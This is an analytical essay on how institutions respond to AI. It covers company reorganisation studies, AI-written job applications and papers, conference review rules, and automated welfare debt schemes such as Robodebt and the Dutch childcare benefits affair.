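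The most worrying change is the fall in junior hiring at Anthropic, from 27% to 9% of new technical hires. Hiring managers now want judgment and the ability to work independently, but Hochstein points out that senior engineers have to start as juniors. Anthropic can hire people trained elsewhere, so hiring few juniors may never look like a fault from inside the company, but it becomes one for the whole industry if most employers do the same. The law firm that pairs its juniors with senior lawyers is paying for training that Anthropic can leave to other companies, at least for now.

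### Whether reorganising caused the gains

Anthropic sells the tool, picked the companies from its own customers and published the results. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) noted, about an earlier study, that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. Companies that tried Claude and cancelled would not be among the 58. These problems are a good reason to ignore the exact percentages, but less of a reason to dismiss the main finding. The simplest sales pitch is that customers should buy more licences, but Anthropic published the failures and reported that tools which fit into the working day without changing it often bring little value.

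The greater difficulty is that companies chose whether to reorganise. Suppose 100 companies adopt AI, 50 of them well run and 50 badly run. AI succeeds at 60% of the well-run companies and 20% of the badly run ones, whether or not they reorganise. If 40 of the well-run companies reorganise but only 10 of the badly run ones do, AI succeeds at 26 of the 50 companies that reorganised (24 well run and 2 badly run) and at 14 of the 50 that did not (6 well run and 8 badly run). An interviewer would find success rates of 52% and 28%, and might wrongly conclude that reorganising nearly doubles the chance of success.

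Comparing uses within the same company would remove this problem. Anthropic's economists have some data for this, with nearly 300 uses at 58 companies, or about five each. But a use's value can also lead to reorganisation, because companies have more reason to reorganise around a very valuable use than around a tool for making slides. The ratings are another weakness, because interviewees judged both how valuable a use was and how much it had changed the organisation, and those who led a long reorganisation will be reluctant to say it produced little value.

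Consultancies often publish surveys in which companies that redesigned their work report larger profits from AI. These surveys have the same problems and add little, since the consultancies sell redesign and one executive usually reports both the redesign and the profits. The interviews are better evidence because they describe particular jobs, so a reader can judge whether the explanation makes sense, as it does for the builder and the equipment manufacturer. The interviews support the idea that complementary changes matter, as they did in electrified factories, but don't show how much.

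The 58 companies are probably also unusual in how far they have reorganised. Executives told Peck (2026, *AI's anti-change agents*) that most companies have given workers AI tools without working out what to do next. A company with many branches could learn more than further interviews would show by giving every branch the same tools, choosing at random which ones reorganise first, and comparing their final output after a year.

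### What usage records can show

AI companies also hold records of what their customers do, so research based on them doesn't rely on anyone's memory. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. Total output, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that were already customers by June 2025, it grew almost fourfold, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers using it more. All of the researchers work for OpenAI or were paid by it as contractors on the study.

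Chatterji and colleagues also linked the records to the accounts of American public companies. Adopters were already larger and more valuable than other companies, and spent more intensively on research and overheads. The researchers read this as a sign that adopters had already invested more in knowledge and organisation. This is direct evidence for the worry about well-run firms, at least when it comes to who buys AI. A simple comparison of profits between adopters and other companies would therefore include advantages that adopters had before they bought ChatGPT. Companies without ChatGPT Enterprise may also be using AI, through a competitor's product or employees' personal accounts, which makes the comparison less clear.

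The Codex records come closer to showing changes in how people work. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% used "skills", shareable saved instructions for complicated tasks. Codex accounted for 99.8% of OpenAI staff's output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% at outside organisations and 16.5% among individual users.

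Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, such differences would be small, since everyone has access to similar models. They think the setting matters, including access to files, what managers expect, and whether the organisation can check the results. That is reasonable, but OpenAI's staff also differ from its customers in skill and enthusiasm, and they have no usage limits. The gap shows that something other than the model matters, but not that reorganisation is responsible.

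Someone who runs several agents at once has changed their own working day, but usage records don't show whether anyone has dropped an approval step or merged two jobs, or whether the company's customers are better off. Skills are the closest thing to a redesign in these records, because someone had to write down how a job should be done. But an officer in the café office could write a skill that still collects all five signatures, share it with the whole department, and appear in the data as one of the department's most advanced users.

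## Hiring and scientific review after applications and papers became easy to write

AI can disrupt an institution that has never adopted it, because outsiders use it. Job applicants have AI write a letter for each job, and researchers have it write papers. Employers and scientific conferences have long received more documents than they could judge thoroughly, so both relied partly on the effort behind a document as a sign of its quality.

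The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 when a signal like this works. Suppose the improved chances from a tailored letter are worth $10 to an applicant. A capable programmer quickly understands the job and can write the letter in $4 worth of time, while a weak one has to puzzle over the job description and would need $15 worth. Only the capable programmer sends a letter, so the employer can tell them apart, even if the job involves no writing. If AI cuts the cost to ten cents for both, both send letters and the employer learns nothing from them.

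The letter worked because writing it took the two programmers different amounts of effort. A flat $5 application fee would cost them the same, so it might reduce the number of applications but would do little to sort them. Anything that replaces the letter has to be easier for the people the institution wants than for everyone else.

Scientific papers also used to be evidence of their authors' knowledge, because proving a new theorem, for example, usually took months and a good understanding of the field. But unlike a cover letter, a correct proof is valuable however little work went into it. Papers that are easy to write should therefore do more harm to a committee choosing people than to one choosing theorems.

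### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30–250, from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Galdin and Silbert could compare the market before and after its release.

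The researchers had a language model score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the job post and understood its goal. A near-copy of another proposal by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other. The website's click records also showed how long most freelancers took to apply after opening a job post.

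Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring to the job improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because freelancers who made more effort wrote better-tailored proposals and were also more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job. Among proposals written with the freelancing website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less time.

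| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Median time spent on an application | 42 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Chance that an application wins the job (before = 100) | 100 | 45 |
| Share of jobs that led to a hire (before = 100) | 100 | 97 |
| Job completion rate (before = 100) | 100 | 99 |

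Applicants put little effort into proposals even before ChatGPT, when half of the timed applications took 42 seconds or less, but the proposals were still informative. Employers needed that information because they get around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the freelance market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tend to need higher pay, and they lose to cheaper competitors when their proposals can't justify the price. Employers learn little from track records, since ratings and other visible characteristics explain only about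 3% of the differences in ability.

These losses come from a simulation that assumes proposals lose all their value while nothing else changes. The model infers ability from freelancers' bids and effort. In reality, AI also helps weak programmers to program. The completion rate in the table barely moved, which would be surprising if employers had started hiring much worse people who had no new help. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website in *Signaling in the Age of AI* and agree that cover letters became less informative, but found no evidence of a change in overall hiring rates or wages. Those findings are compatible with a change in who gets the jobs, which is more important and harder to check.

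The simulation also suggests why the problem may last. Employers could set applicants a short test, but they have little reason to, because lower prices make up for weaker freelancers and leave employers very slightly better off. The freelancers lose about 4% of what they gained from the market. Freelancer.com also has little reason to discourage AI proposals, since it offers its writing tool to paying subscribers.

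### Interviews by AI

An employer that no longer trusts letters can interview more people, but interviews take up recruiters' time. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, summarises a randomised trial of AI interviewers by the economists Jabarian and Henkel. The firm in the trial received 70,884 applications, and a lottery assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire.

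The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that went straight to a human or an AI interviewer. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention than the human interviews.

More offers could simply mean lower standards, so retention is the more interesting result. But its meaning depends on whether the researchers divide by applicants or by hires. Suppose 1,000 applicants interviewed by humans produce 100 hires, of whom 80 stay, and 1,000 interviewed by AI produce 110 hires, of whom 88 stay. Retention per applicant has risen by 10%, yet 80% of hires stay in both cases. The employer still benefits from finding ten more acceptable people in the same pool, but it hasn't become better at telling good applicants from bad ones.

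AI interviews might do better for at least two reasons. An AI interviewer is available at any hour, so fewer applicants may give up while they wait, which would be a gain in capacity. It may also ask more consistent questions and give recruiters better information, which would repair selection. A firm can't tell which explanation is right from offers, starts and short-term retention, and people can stay for months in jobs they do badly. It could find out by having both a human and an AI interview the same applicants, then checking which set of transcripts better predicts how well the hires perform a year later.

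The trial shows that a firm can hand a large part of its hiring process to AI without an obvious loss. This is a redesign, since the AI asks the questions and people still make the decision. But Jabarian and Henkel compared AI interviews with human ones, not with letters, so the trial doesn't measure how much of the information that letters no longer provide can be recovered through interviews. An interview should be harder to fake than a letter, though applicants can also get help from AI during a call. According to the review, an AI interview might also reward a style of speaking that has nothing to do with the job.

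### Sixty thousand papers

ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received about 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from a theoretical computer science conference. The 2027 figure is larger than the total for all previous years, according to a post Hiemstra (2026) shared on Mastodon. Machine learning was already growing fast, so AI doesn't explain all of the increase, but it is hard to think of anything else that could triple submissions in one year. At three reviews per paper, the 2027 submissions need 180,000 reviews.

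Some authors don't seem to have read what they submitted. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contain blanks marked "TBD" or results described in the paper as placeholders. In one, five tables have notes that all the values are simulated and should be replaced with real results. Shah points out that this doesn't prove AI was involved. Twenty papers are also a tiny share of 60,000, although he was collecting examples rather than trying to count every case.

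Shah is also an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). In August 2026 he chose ten submissions that were heading for rejection without review and invited their authors to discuss them. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, describes the results. One author withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the meeting. Authors turned up for the other seven papers, but for three of these they could not answer even basic questions, such as what a symbol meant. According to the TMLR blog, most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

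TMLR rejected all ten papers, but they were heading for rejection anyway. The conversations therefore confirmed the editor's judgment without improving on it, and they don't show how many authors with good-looking papers would fail the same test. TMLR could find out by inviting authors from a random sample of papers.

### Reviewers who use AI

Reviewers use AI too, even where the rules forbid it. The machine-learning conference ICML received over 24,000 papers in 2026 and had 17,000 reviewers. It randomly assigned some of them to a rule that either banned AI or allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using AI anyway. Under the permissive rule, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use. Only 1,486 people answered the survey, and those who had broken the rules had more reason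 to ignore it, so the true shares may well be higher.

The choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or final decisions, though reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5–7% longer. This doesn't mean that AI has no effect on reviewing, because the trial compared two rules, and so many people broke the ban that the two groups behaved more alike than they would have if everyone had complied. The trial also can't show whether the decisions were good. A conference can still conclude that an unenforced ban achieves very little.

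Some organisers have come to accept AI. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in its 2026 papers but will allow it with disclosure in 2027, as Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*. Disclosure rules depend on honesty, however, and Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, says that in two months three reputable journals asked him to review papers that were largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required disclosure, but in each case it was missing or incomplete. When he told the editors, they said they would do nothing, though he could mention his concerns in a critical review. In some cases they said they couldn't do anything, and pointed to the journal's corporate publisher. Munger identified the papers by their style, so he could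 be wrong about some.

His title suggests a simpler policy of rejecting bad papers because they are bad. Editors would no longer have to prove who wrote a paper, but somebody would still have to read it closely enough to see that it is bad, and reviewers are already short of time.

AI can also expose a paper's faults to its authors, who are best placed to correct them, before the paper reaches a reviewer. Google offers authors at several conferences private feedback from its Paper Assistant Tool. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 35.4% of ICML respondents with theoretical results said the tool found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it led them to run new experiments. Google staff co-wrote the announcement and the figures come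 from authors who chose to reply, but spending an hour repairing a proof is a fairly concrete sign of a real fault.

Software has exposed a fault in peer review itself in at least one case. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, mentions an algorithmic audit that scanned half a million papers and found more than 10,000 conflict-of-interest violations. No editor could have checked that many papers by hand. Whether the audit leads to any repair depends on how the journals respond.

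### The new rules at STOC

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further than most in changing its process. Its 99-member programme committee feared a flood of papers whose authors could not explain them. After long debates it voted for several experimental rules for 2027:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
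- Authors give their names, and the organisers make every submission public.
- At least one author records a video of 20–30 minutes explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose it.

In early November 2026, STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers. The committee's document gives about 800 submissions for "STOC'25 and STOC'26", which almost certainly means 800 each rather than 800 in total. Two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just grown by 50% and 66%, and the committee expected 1,200–1,600 submissions for 2027. Growth of 50% from 800 a year would give 1,200, while the same growth from 400 would give only 600.

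Submissions roughly doubled, to just above the top of the forecast, despite rules meant to restrain them. Without the rules, there might have been more. The number under review may be lower than 1,665, because authors had until 16 November to upload a video and STOC treats a paper without one as withdrawn. The committee should publish the number of withdrawals, which would give a rough idea of how many authors could not or would not explain their papers.

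The limit of five submissions per author restrains only very productive people, such as the author named on five consecutive papers in the list. It hardly matters if most of the growth comes from newcomers who each submit a single paper. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that the limit may also hurt students with an active adviser, because an adviser already on five submissions can't be an author on a student's paper as well.

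The video is a better idea because it is much easier for people who understand their proofs. They can talk about a proof for 20 minutes without much preparation, while someone who had AI generate it must first learn what it means. The committee could also feasibly watch the videos. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos last about 700 hours, or seven hours per member if one member watches each video.

An author can still read out a script that AI wrote, though Fortnow thinks this would be easy to notice. He worries more about authors who aren't native English speakers, and with good reason. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A reviewer with too many papers could use that rule to reject an excellent proof because its author speaks hesitantly. A short live conversation like Shah's would test understanding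 more directly, but organising 1,665 of them would be a lot of work.

Naming authors can also make review less fair. STOC introduced anonymous submissions in 2023. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and names make it easier to find reviewers without a conflict of interest. But hurried reviewers may rely on a famous name, which is unfair to unknown authors. A famous name is not necessarily informative either, since reputation was a poor guide to ability on Freelancer.com, at least.

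Public submissions let reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality. Fortnow notes that recent models have become much better at checking proofs, so committee members could concentrate on whether a result matters. TMLR is trying a similar division of labour, in which each paper gets one AI review that covers only soundness. This looks more like redesign than a workaround, because it starts from the question of which part of reviewing needs a person. But public submissions also let anyone build on authors' unfinished ideas, possibly with AI, so some authors may hold papers back.

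Whether these rules are sensible depends partly on what STOC is for. The committee gives two purposes, selecting the best papers and giving researchers a place to meet. These can conflict when an author can't explain an important theorem, because rejecting the paper damages the selection and accepting it may produce a useless talk. Fortnow would like conferences to focus on bringing the community together, a goal that makes the video requirement easy to defend. Hiemstra would go further and have conferences only invite speakers, which would end the flood of submissions but give whoever chooses the speakers a great deal of power. STOC's sister conference, FOCS, is still asking its community what to change through the non-binding *FOCS community survey* by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, which runs until January 2027.

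### Counting papers was already a bad way to hire

Universities hire researchers largely based on their papers, so papers becoming easier to write affects hiring too. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three works of each candidate's choice from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the ideas at a blackboard. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes the proposal and broadly supports it.

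He also says the problem is older than AI. Young researchers were already publishing many papers with just enough content to get into a conference, because committees counted papers. His co-blogger had heard the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." Recommendation letters were also hard to interpret, since computer scientists tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying. Many letters now seem to be AI-generated, which makes them even less informative.

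| Practice | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employers reading tailored proposals on Freelancer.com | Predicted who would complete the job | No longer predict it |
| Authors deciding for themselves whether a paper is good enough for STOC | Kept most weak papers out, according to the committee | Fails if authors don't know the standard |
| Universities counting a candidate's papers | Rewarded quantity over quality | Rewards it even more |
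| Universities reading recommendation letters | Hard to interpret | Harder to interpret |

AI damaged a useful screening method in the top two rows and worsened an existing dysfunction in the bottom two. The increase in documents alone doesn't show this difference, but the remedy depends on it. An employer that has lost a useful signal needs a new one, while a university that counts papers would do better to stop counting, whatever happens with AI.

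Fortnow asks why it took AI for his field to put quality over quantity. He has been a department chair, and people like him knew for years that counting papers was a fault, so AI can't have revealed it. AI instead made it harder to tolerate. A count of papers was a poor measure when each paper took months, and it becomes nearly worthless when a candidate can generate them in bulk. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic suggests that ordinary papers may already have lost their value in this way and that only the number of good ones matters now. People with some influence are proposing a redesign, so those who think AI exposes dysfunction are partly right about the result, but they are wrong here about how it comes about.

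The July 2026 cut-off is sensible because earlier papers took more effort and so still carry some of the old information. But the cut-off favours older candidates, who can submit a long list of earlier work while a new student has only three papers.

The limit also wouldn't remove the reward for mass production. Suppose one paper in ten is excellent. A candidate who writes five papers will more likely than not have no excellent one to submit, while a candidate who writes thirty with AI can expect to have three. The committee would ignore the other twenty-seven, but the candidate would still have gained by writing them. The blackboard talk is therefore the more important half of the proposal, because it requires the candidate to understand all three papers, and generating more papers doesn't help with that.

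All of this takes time. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), in which 32 mathematicians also call for different incentives, concedes that many of the changes it proposes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked each faculty candidate to upload one paper so that the department would have a manageable amount to read, but he isn't sure that anyone always read it. A department that adopts the new three-paper limit without setting aside time for reading will still be counting papers instead of reading them.

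## Welfare agencies that automated a faulty rule

People who depend on state benefits have only one agency to deal with, so a fault in its procedures can harm them far more than losing a job to a cheaper competitor harms a freelancer, who can bid for the next one. In the 2010s, agencies in Australia and the Netherlands demanded large repayments from many people who owed little or nothing, and both agencies relied partly on automation. Neither used generative AI. The Australian system, known as Robodebt, matched two sets of records and did some arithmetic, while the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model trained on past cases. Both affairs ended in inquiries that could question officials under oath, so the evidence about who knew of the fault, and when, is better than for any of the companies.

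### How an average became a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. A simplified benefit might pay $600 a fortnight (all sums are in Australian dollars), less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job, earns nothing and correctly claims $600 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year.

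The tax office had one figure for her income, $26,000 for the year. Robodebt spread this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appeared to earn $1,000 in each, even when she had no job. Someone with that income is entitled to only 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $150 a fortnight. The system therefore calculated that she had been overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights and billed her for $5,850. A 10% penalty raised the bill to $6,435, although she owed nothing.

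The average is right for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It would also have been right for the shop worker if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to state the financial year. People with irregular earnings are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's reprint of the official inquiry's overview, describes how payments were checked before Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared its records with the tax office's and picked out the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details of the payments. Officers used averages only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

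Robodebt removed the officer from the process. Recipients got a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files it used to review in a year. It left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. Some recipients had to account for their earnings from five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

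Even people who replied could end up with a false debt. If they confirmed the yearly figure, which was often correct, the system averaged it without warning them. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averages.

### Five years of legal warnings

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and law. Its lawyers raised doubts before Robodebt existed.

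| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The 2015 proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancelled debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned | Human Services corrected those cases and carried on averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services neither had the draft completed nor acted on it |
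| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for one woman's debt | Human Services recalculated it as nil, hoping to end her court case, and asked for more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on them in November 2019 |

LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the inquiry found no evidence that Social Services passed on the 2014 advice at the time. But its conclusion still reached ministers in February 2015, in a Human Services note that mentioned the scheme would need a change in the law. People with the authority to act therefore knew about the problem before the scheme began.

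They also had strong reasons to leave it alone. The government expected the budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. A lawful version would have required Parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier, and the inquiry thought this would certainly have met opposition.

### Why complaints did not stop Robodebt

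Debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so few people could tell what was wrong with the calculation. Those who appealed to the tribunal often won, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The next person with the same problem therefore had to work out the argument from scratch, and the department could attribute each defeat to one person's missing payslips.

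The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a better chance of stopping the scheme. In January 2017, after weeks of press reports about false debts, the Ombudsman began an inquiry and Human Services paused the online system. Social Services first provided legal advice in favour of averaging that was written after the inquiry began. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with it. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and Human Services resumed it. For the next two years, ministers and officials used that report to answer critics.

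The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled Social Services while the departments were preparing the cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people. The commission referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions made during its investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings. It had at first decided to take no action, and reconsidered only after its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest.

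### Who stopped it and what it cost

Two women, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Their cases forced the government to get the Solicitor-General's advice, and in November 2019 it settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration that an average could not prove a debt. A class action that began the same month secured the refunds. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for money it had wrongly kept, and soon afterwards the government promised to repay it.

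The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. A first class-action settlement distributed another $112 million in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes the average payment about $3,800. People who ask for an individual assessment of their losses will wait until at least mid-2028.

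Robodebt was meant to save money, but the government lost money on settlements and on wages for the many temporary staff who handled enquiries when the online system failed. The refunds only returned money it should never have taken.

The public inquiry came only after a change of government in 2022. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need a new law, that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions, and that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to appeal, and let independent experts examine the algorithms.

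The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and the Ombudsman. These are real redesigns because they make it harder for a legal warning to get lost between two departments. The government also accepted the other numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but under those on automation it only had to "consider" a new legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions, so it could accept both without changing anything.

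### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks later whether they were entitled to it. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, officials reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

If childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €10,000, a mother who could document only €1,500 of her €2,000 share had to repay the full €10,000 under the all-or-nothing rule. A rule that reclaimed only the missing amount would have cost her €500. Officials also refused affordable repayment plans to parents they considered grossly negligent or dishonest, so a missing receipt could lead to years of debt. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

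From 2013 the tax authority used the risk model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors, based on earlier cases, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. An April 2022 analysis, summarised in a Dutch senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2024), found that an indicator linked to people's citizen service number had a discriminatory effect. The group selected for checks often included single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. Officials also used the scores for purposes other than choosing whom to check.

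The two faults multiplied each other's effects. For example, the model might give two mothers with the same €500 shortfall different chances of a check, 2% for one and 20% for the other. If officials always found the shortfall when they checked, and the all-or-nothing rule then made the mother repay €10,000, the expected losses would be €200 and €2,000. If officials reclaimed only the missing €500, they would be €10 and €100. The model makes the second mother's expected loss ten times the first's, and the rule makes both losses twenty times what they would be if officials reclaimed only the shortfall.

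The rule ruined families even when no algorithm was involved, so popular accounts that blame an algorithm for the whole affair overstate its role. In 2014, for example, an anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used, without evidence against each family. Choosing whom to check at random, instead of using the model, would have made the checks fairer, but an unlucky parent would still have lost €10,000.

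People inside the tax authority knew about the problem at least two years before the courts changed their position. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had treated those parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until late 2020. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of the families in August 2017, but could only make recommendations. Parents who went to court received incomplete files and faced judges who agreed with the tax authority's reading of the law.

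The parents' lawyer, a few members of parliament, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept asking for documents, and from 2018 their work made the affair a national scandal. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, the 2024 report of a wider parliamentary inquiry, concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law. In a speech presenting it, the inquiry's chair, van Nispen (2024), described a ruthless hunt for fraud in a hardened political climate. Judges and members of parliament had helped cause the dysfunction, so complaining to them was unlikely to end it.

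The government has offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 since the end of 2020, and more to those who can show larger losses. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation in late 2024. But it is still not fully clear how the risk model came about. According to a January 2025 letter from the finance ministry's benefits directorate, members of parliament were asking for one last attempt to reconstruct its origins (DG Toeslagen, 2025). An institution that can't find out why it chose its criteria will struggle to show that it won't choose similar ones again.

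### Whether scale entrenched the faults or exposed them

Automation made Robodebt possible. The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old pace of 20,000 a year. But automation did more than speed up an old fault, because averaging income had been a tolerable shortcut while an officer checked the result. It became a serious dysfunction when the department removed the officer and treated the average as proof.

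There is also a good case that scale exposed the faulty rule. Earlier trials had attracted little attention, but about three months after the department started sending 20,000 letters a week, newspapers and social media were full of stories about false debts. Large numbers also make a court challenge more likely. If one person in 100,000 is willing and able to sue the government, going from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 a week raises the expected number of lawsuits from one every five years to about ten a year.

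Yet the scheme survived for almost three years after the public learned about it. The department could end individual challenges by cancelling the disputed debt, as it tried to do with Masterton's. The scheme's scale made the harm public, but the government changed the process only when it faced a legal case it could not win. Masterton and Amato could have made the same legal argument even if they had been the only two people affected.

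In the Netherlands, the large number of cases may even have protected the rule for a while, because each lost appeal added to the case law in its favour. Hundreds of the parents who successfully challenged the rule had used the same childminding agency, and many had the same lawyer, who could see that the tax authority was treating all of them alike. If they had been scattered across the country, each might have assumed that they had filled in a form wrongly.

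Managers in both countries had learned of the fault from their own lawyers, and the public learned of it only after the agencies had harmed many people. Neither affair therefore supports the hopeful view that automation will reveal faults to managers, who can then repair them. Human Services ran pilots in 2015 in which only about 40% of recipients made contact, but it never properly evaluated them. It could have found out how often averaging produced false debts simply by asking employers for the payslips in a few hundred of those cases.

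### Nevada's AI for unemployment appeals

From 2027, programmes such as Medicaid and food assistance will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, and American states are giving some of the extra work to generative AI, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). This could spare people long waits. It could also make burdensome checks easy enough to run that states keep them, as automation did in Australia. States have reason to be careful. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes an older automated system in Michigan that accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud and was wrong in 93% of cases.

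Nevada has gone further than most states by using AI to draft rulings. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Google's AI tool drafts that ruling from the transcript, the documents and the relevant law, for the referee to approve. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the state was about to start using the $2.6 million system.

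The agency did apply some of the lessons of Robodebt. A referee must sign off on every ruling. The agency tested the tool on old appeals, found that it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, and delayed the launch to fix these problems. It also abandoned a separate AI project for invoices because the benefits did not appear. That cancellation seems like a good sign, because Human Services in Australia launched Robodebt nationwide with known problems unresolved. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, treats the cancellation as a bad sign.

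Driscoll is more persuasive about the referees. Google's contract requires the tool to be right in at least 90% of cases, as judged by state employees. At that rate, 1,000 appeals could include 100 wrong drafts, and referees who catch 80 of them would still issue 20 wrong rulings. Referees who often reject drafts also slow down a process the agency adopted for its speed. Nobody yet knows whether Nevada's referees will approve a growing share of drafts over time, as the GitHub reviewers did with AI-written code.

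Nevada has applied the lesson about appeals least. The state can use AI without claimants' consent, claimants can't opt out, and Driscoll found it unclear whether the state would tell them. Someone who doesn't know that software summarised the hearing is less likely to check whether it left out their main argument. This matters more here than in most offices because the tool is used in appeals, where people go to get earlier mistakes corrected.

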